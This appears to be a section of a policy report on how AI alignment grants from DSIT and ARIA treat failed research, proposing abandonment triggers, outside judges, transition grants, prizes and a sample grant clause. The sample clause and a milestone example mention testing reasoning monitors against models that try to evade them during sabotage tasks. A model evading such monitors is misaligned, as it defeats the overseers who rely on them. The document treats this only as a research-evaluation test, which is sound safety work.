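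### What alignment grants reward now

The Alignment Project is an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched in 2025. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has published the standard agreement for the projects it funds. The other funders in the coalition may use different terms.

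One of those partners is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is the template for its own grants.

| Term | DSIT | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the grant | Monthly | Quarterly |
| If the grantee wants to change the research | Not allowed | Needs the funder's written agreement |
| If progress is unsatisfactory | The funder may end the grant and reclaim money already spent | The funder may end the grant if agreed remedies fail |
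| Notice for ending a grant without fault | 30 working days, by either side | 60 days, by either side |
| Redundancy costs for staff | None | Normal legal costs, for named staff hired for the project |

DSIT's grantees must also tell the department immediately about anything that threatens to interfere with the funded work. A researcher whose main experiment has failed may therefore have to report it to a funder that can call her progress unsatisfactory and ask for its money back. The department must normally give a grantee the chance to fix a problem, and it can respond to a review by redefining the goals. But the department decides whether progress is satisfactory, and the agreement's dispute procedure doesn't cover decisions to withhold money or end a grant.

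ARIA's terms are gentler. It can demand the whole grant back only for offences such as fraud, or if the money turns out to be an illegal subsidy. If it ends a grant when the grantee is not at fault, it pays the grantee's unavoidable costs, up to the size of the grant. It doesn't have to pay them if the grantee gives notice, so a group that has lost faith in its project is better off waiting for ARIA to end the grant. ARIA could fix this by paying the same costs whoever ends the grant.

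Neither agreement rewards a grantee for reporting that a line of research has failed. Both let the funder leave at short notice, which makes it hard to promise the job security in Manso's scheme. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's separate Challenge Fund awards up to £200,000 a project and pays monthly in arrears on the basis of milestone reports. A small charity on those terms has little money to cover its expenses while it looks for a new research subject.

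Public funders have good reasons for such rules, since they must protect taxpayers' money from people who take it and do nothing. They could still make exceptions without redrafting their standard conditions, because both agreements have a covering letter that overrides those conditions and has space for agreed amendments. DSIT's version also has a table of milestones. A milestone such as "test the monitor against a model that is trying to evade it, and publish the result by month nine" counts as met whether the monitor passes or fails.

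### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has changed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because AI advanced faster than the agency expected. The programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

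ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He says he was responding to a trend across four or five models, and that he now expected many of the abilities the award was meant to produce to arrive soon without it.

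Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the competition so late. When he told two colleagues that they would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed as soon as they called him. A written condition would have made everyone aware from the start that stopping was an option.

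*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, reports that the £18 million went to the programme's tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Ammann, by then the programme director, gives as a second reason for the new plan that international agreement on using AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

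ARIA moved money in response to evidence and publicly explained why, which funders rarely do. The evidence was that the current paradigm was doing better than expected, which is the opposite of a paradigm change. But ARIA's explanation mentions no condition set in advance, so outsiders can't judge whether it acted early or late. Four or five models built by similar methods are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent signs, and METR's tasks measure software work in general, whereas ARIA needed AI that could write proofs. ARIA could have put a condition into the original call, such as "We will make no award if a publicly available model can already complete half of these 40 proof tasks."

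The timing kept the damage small. ARIA had not yet awarded the main grant, so it had no £18 million project to close, though the teams that had prepared proposals lost the chance to win it. A funder that schedules its review just before its largest payment loses less by changing its mind than one that reviews a year later.

Ammann also lists assumptions that ARIA is still watching, including how well alignment methods carry over to much more capable systems or to a new paradigm, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The plan gives no measure for either. ARIA would have to pay for any response mainly with money it hasn't yet allocated, since its tooling work is fully funded and the programme ends in 2027. Its current cybersecurity call suits such a response better than a large award would, because ARIA reviews applications every quarter, may fund nobody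 in a given round, and has its teams work in eight-week cycles.

### Five instruments and how people could game them

The simplest change would be to ask every applicant for a condition under which they would abandon their agenda. The requirement has to cover every applicant because reviewers will probably prefer a confident proposal to one that admits how it might fail. Applicants could choose a condition that will almost never be met, or one that can be met only after the grant ends. A funder can discourage this by asking applicants how likely the condition is to be met during the grant, then showing the condition and the estimate to a critic of the agenda. If the applicant says 25% and the critic says 2%, the condition needs rewriting. Funders can also misuse a condition as an excuse to drop a group they have tired of.

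A named outside judge protects both sides against that if the judge is independent. The grantee may propose a friend, and the funder may propose someone who depends on its grants. People who know an agenda well enough to judge it often work on it or on a rival. Independence is especially difficult for the Alignment Project, because its supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and many triggers would concern those companies' own models. Both sides should therefore choose the judge before the grant starts, and the fee should be the same whatever the verdict. ARIA already has a similar arrangement for a much easier question, paying one outside partner to attack the software that its cybersecurity teams build.

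A guaranteed salary after a triggered stop does for a grantee what the £40,000 did in the example. But the salary might attract people who would like a paid break, and it gives a bored group a reason to make its own method fail. So it should be worth clearly less than success, and the group should have to show that it ran a fair test. Paying it as a lump sum is better than stopping payments once the researcher finds a job, which would reward her for looking slowly.

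A transition grant helps only those who move to another agenda. It can probably be smaller than Myers's estimates suggest, and in the earlier switching example a subsidy of just over 0.8 was enough. Some groups may relabel their old work to get the grant. A monitoring group, for example, could call the same experiments "oversight of opaque reasoning". Someone who already works on the new agenda should therefore read the plan, and will usually spot the relabelling. A limit of one transition grant every five years would prevent groups from moving every two years from one subsidised subject to the next. The funder should also expect little in the first year, because asking for strong results within six months will push the group back towards what it already knows.

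Prizes for published negative results reward the researchers who fare worst under other incentives. They also encourage people to test methods that nobody believed in, or to test good methods carelessly. One remedy is to ask several forecasters before the experiment how likely the method is to work, then pay in proportion to how surprising the result is. If they gave the method an 80% chance, its failure carries log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, of surprise, compared with only 0.15 bits if they gave it 10%. Researchers could ask friends to give high forecasts, so the funder should choose the forecasters and pay them for accuracy. Catching careless work still requires a second team, or at least a reviewer who reads the code.

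### A sample clause

The clause below combines most of these instruments. It is for a group that works on monitoring models' written reasoning and has published a question about undetected sabotage, similar to the one proposed earlier for a forecasting market. The figures are invented.

> 1. *Trigger.* This clause applies if the question in Annex A resolves as YES, or if the group's own monitor catches at least 90% of the sabotage tasks in Annex A when a model is not trying to evade it but misses at least 20% when the model is. The funder will pay a listed evaluator to run the Annex A test once a year.
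> 2. *Reporting.* The group will report a trigger within ten working days. The funder will not treat the report, or the result behind it, as unsatisfactory progress. For nine months after the report, it will not end the grant unless the group is at fault.
> 3. *Judge.* [Name], whom both sides chose before the grant began, will decide within 30 days whether the trigger has occurred and will publish the reasons. The judge's fee does not depend on the verdict.
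> 4. *Response.* Within 60 days of a verdict that the trigger has occurred, the group will publish its choice to stop, switch or continue.
>    - If it stops, the funder will pay each named member of staff six months' salary as a lump sum and recover the rest of the unspent grant.
>    - If it switches, it will keep the unspent grant for a new agenda, once a reviewer who works on that agenda agrees that it is new. The first review of results will take place after 12 months.
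>    - If it continues, it will publish its reasons and start no new monitoring projects. The grant will end at its next anniversary unless the judge accepts the reasons.
> 5. *Early warning.* If the group reports its own failed test before any outsider publishes one, the lump sum in paragraph 4 will be eight months' salary.
> 6. *Publication.* The group will publish the data and code behind its own test within 90 days. The funder will hold back a quarter of any lump sum until it does.
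> 7. *Changes.* Both sides may agree on a new trigger at any time before one has occurred. They will keep every version public.

Suppose three people hold a three-year grant of £900,000, each costs £80,000 a year, and the trigger occurs halfway through. If they stop after giving early warning, the funder pays £160,000 in lump sums and recovers the other £290,000 of the remaining £450,000.

Whether they would report the failure depends mainly on how soon they could find other work. If they keep quiet, they receive 18 more months of salary. If they report it, they receive eight months' pay plus whatever they earn elsewhere during those 18 months. They earn more by reporting if they can find a job at the same salary within eight months. A university researcher who must wait for the next round of academic hiring may need longer, so a funder could offer her more.

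The 90% requirement in the first paragraph is meant to stop a group from building a poor monitor to collect the money. It wouldn't stop a group that trained its monitor only on easy cases, so the judge would have to look at how the group built it. A group could also continue after every trigger and publish weak reasons, but this would gain it at most a year. The third paragraph is the most likely to fail, because few people both know enough to judge such a question and have no stake in the answer.

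A public body may be unable to sign the whole clause. DSIT's standard terms exclude compensation payments to staff from the costs that a grant can cover, and require consent for extra severance pay. A charitable foundation could try the clause first, offering it to a randomly chosen 30 of 60 similar projects. If triggers occurred in 30% of the projects, there would be about nine in each half, enough to detect a large difference in how many groups report a failure but not a small one.
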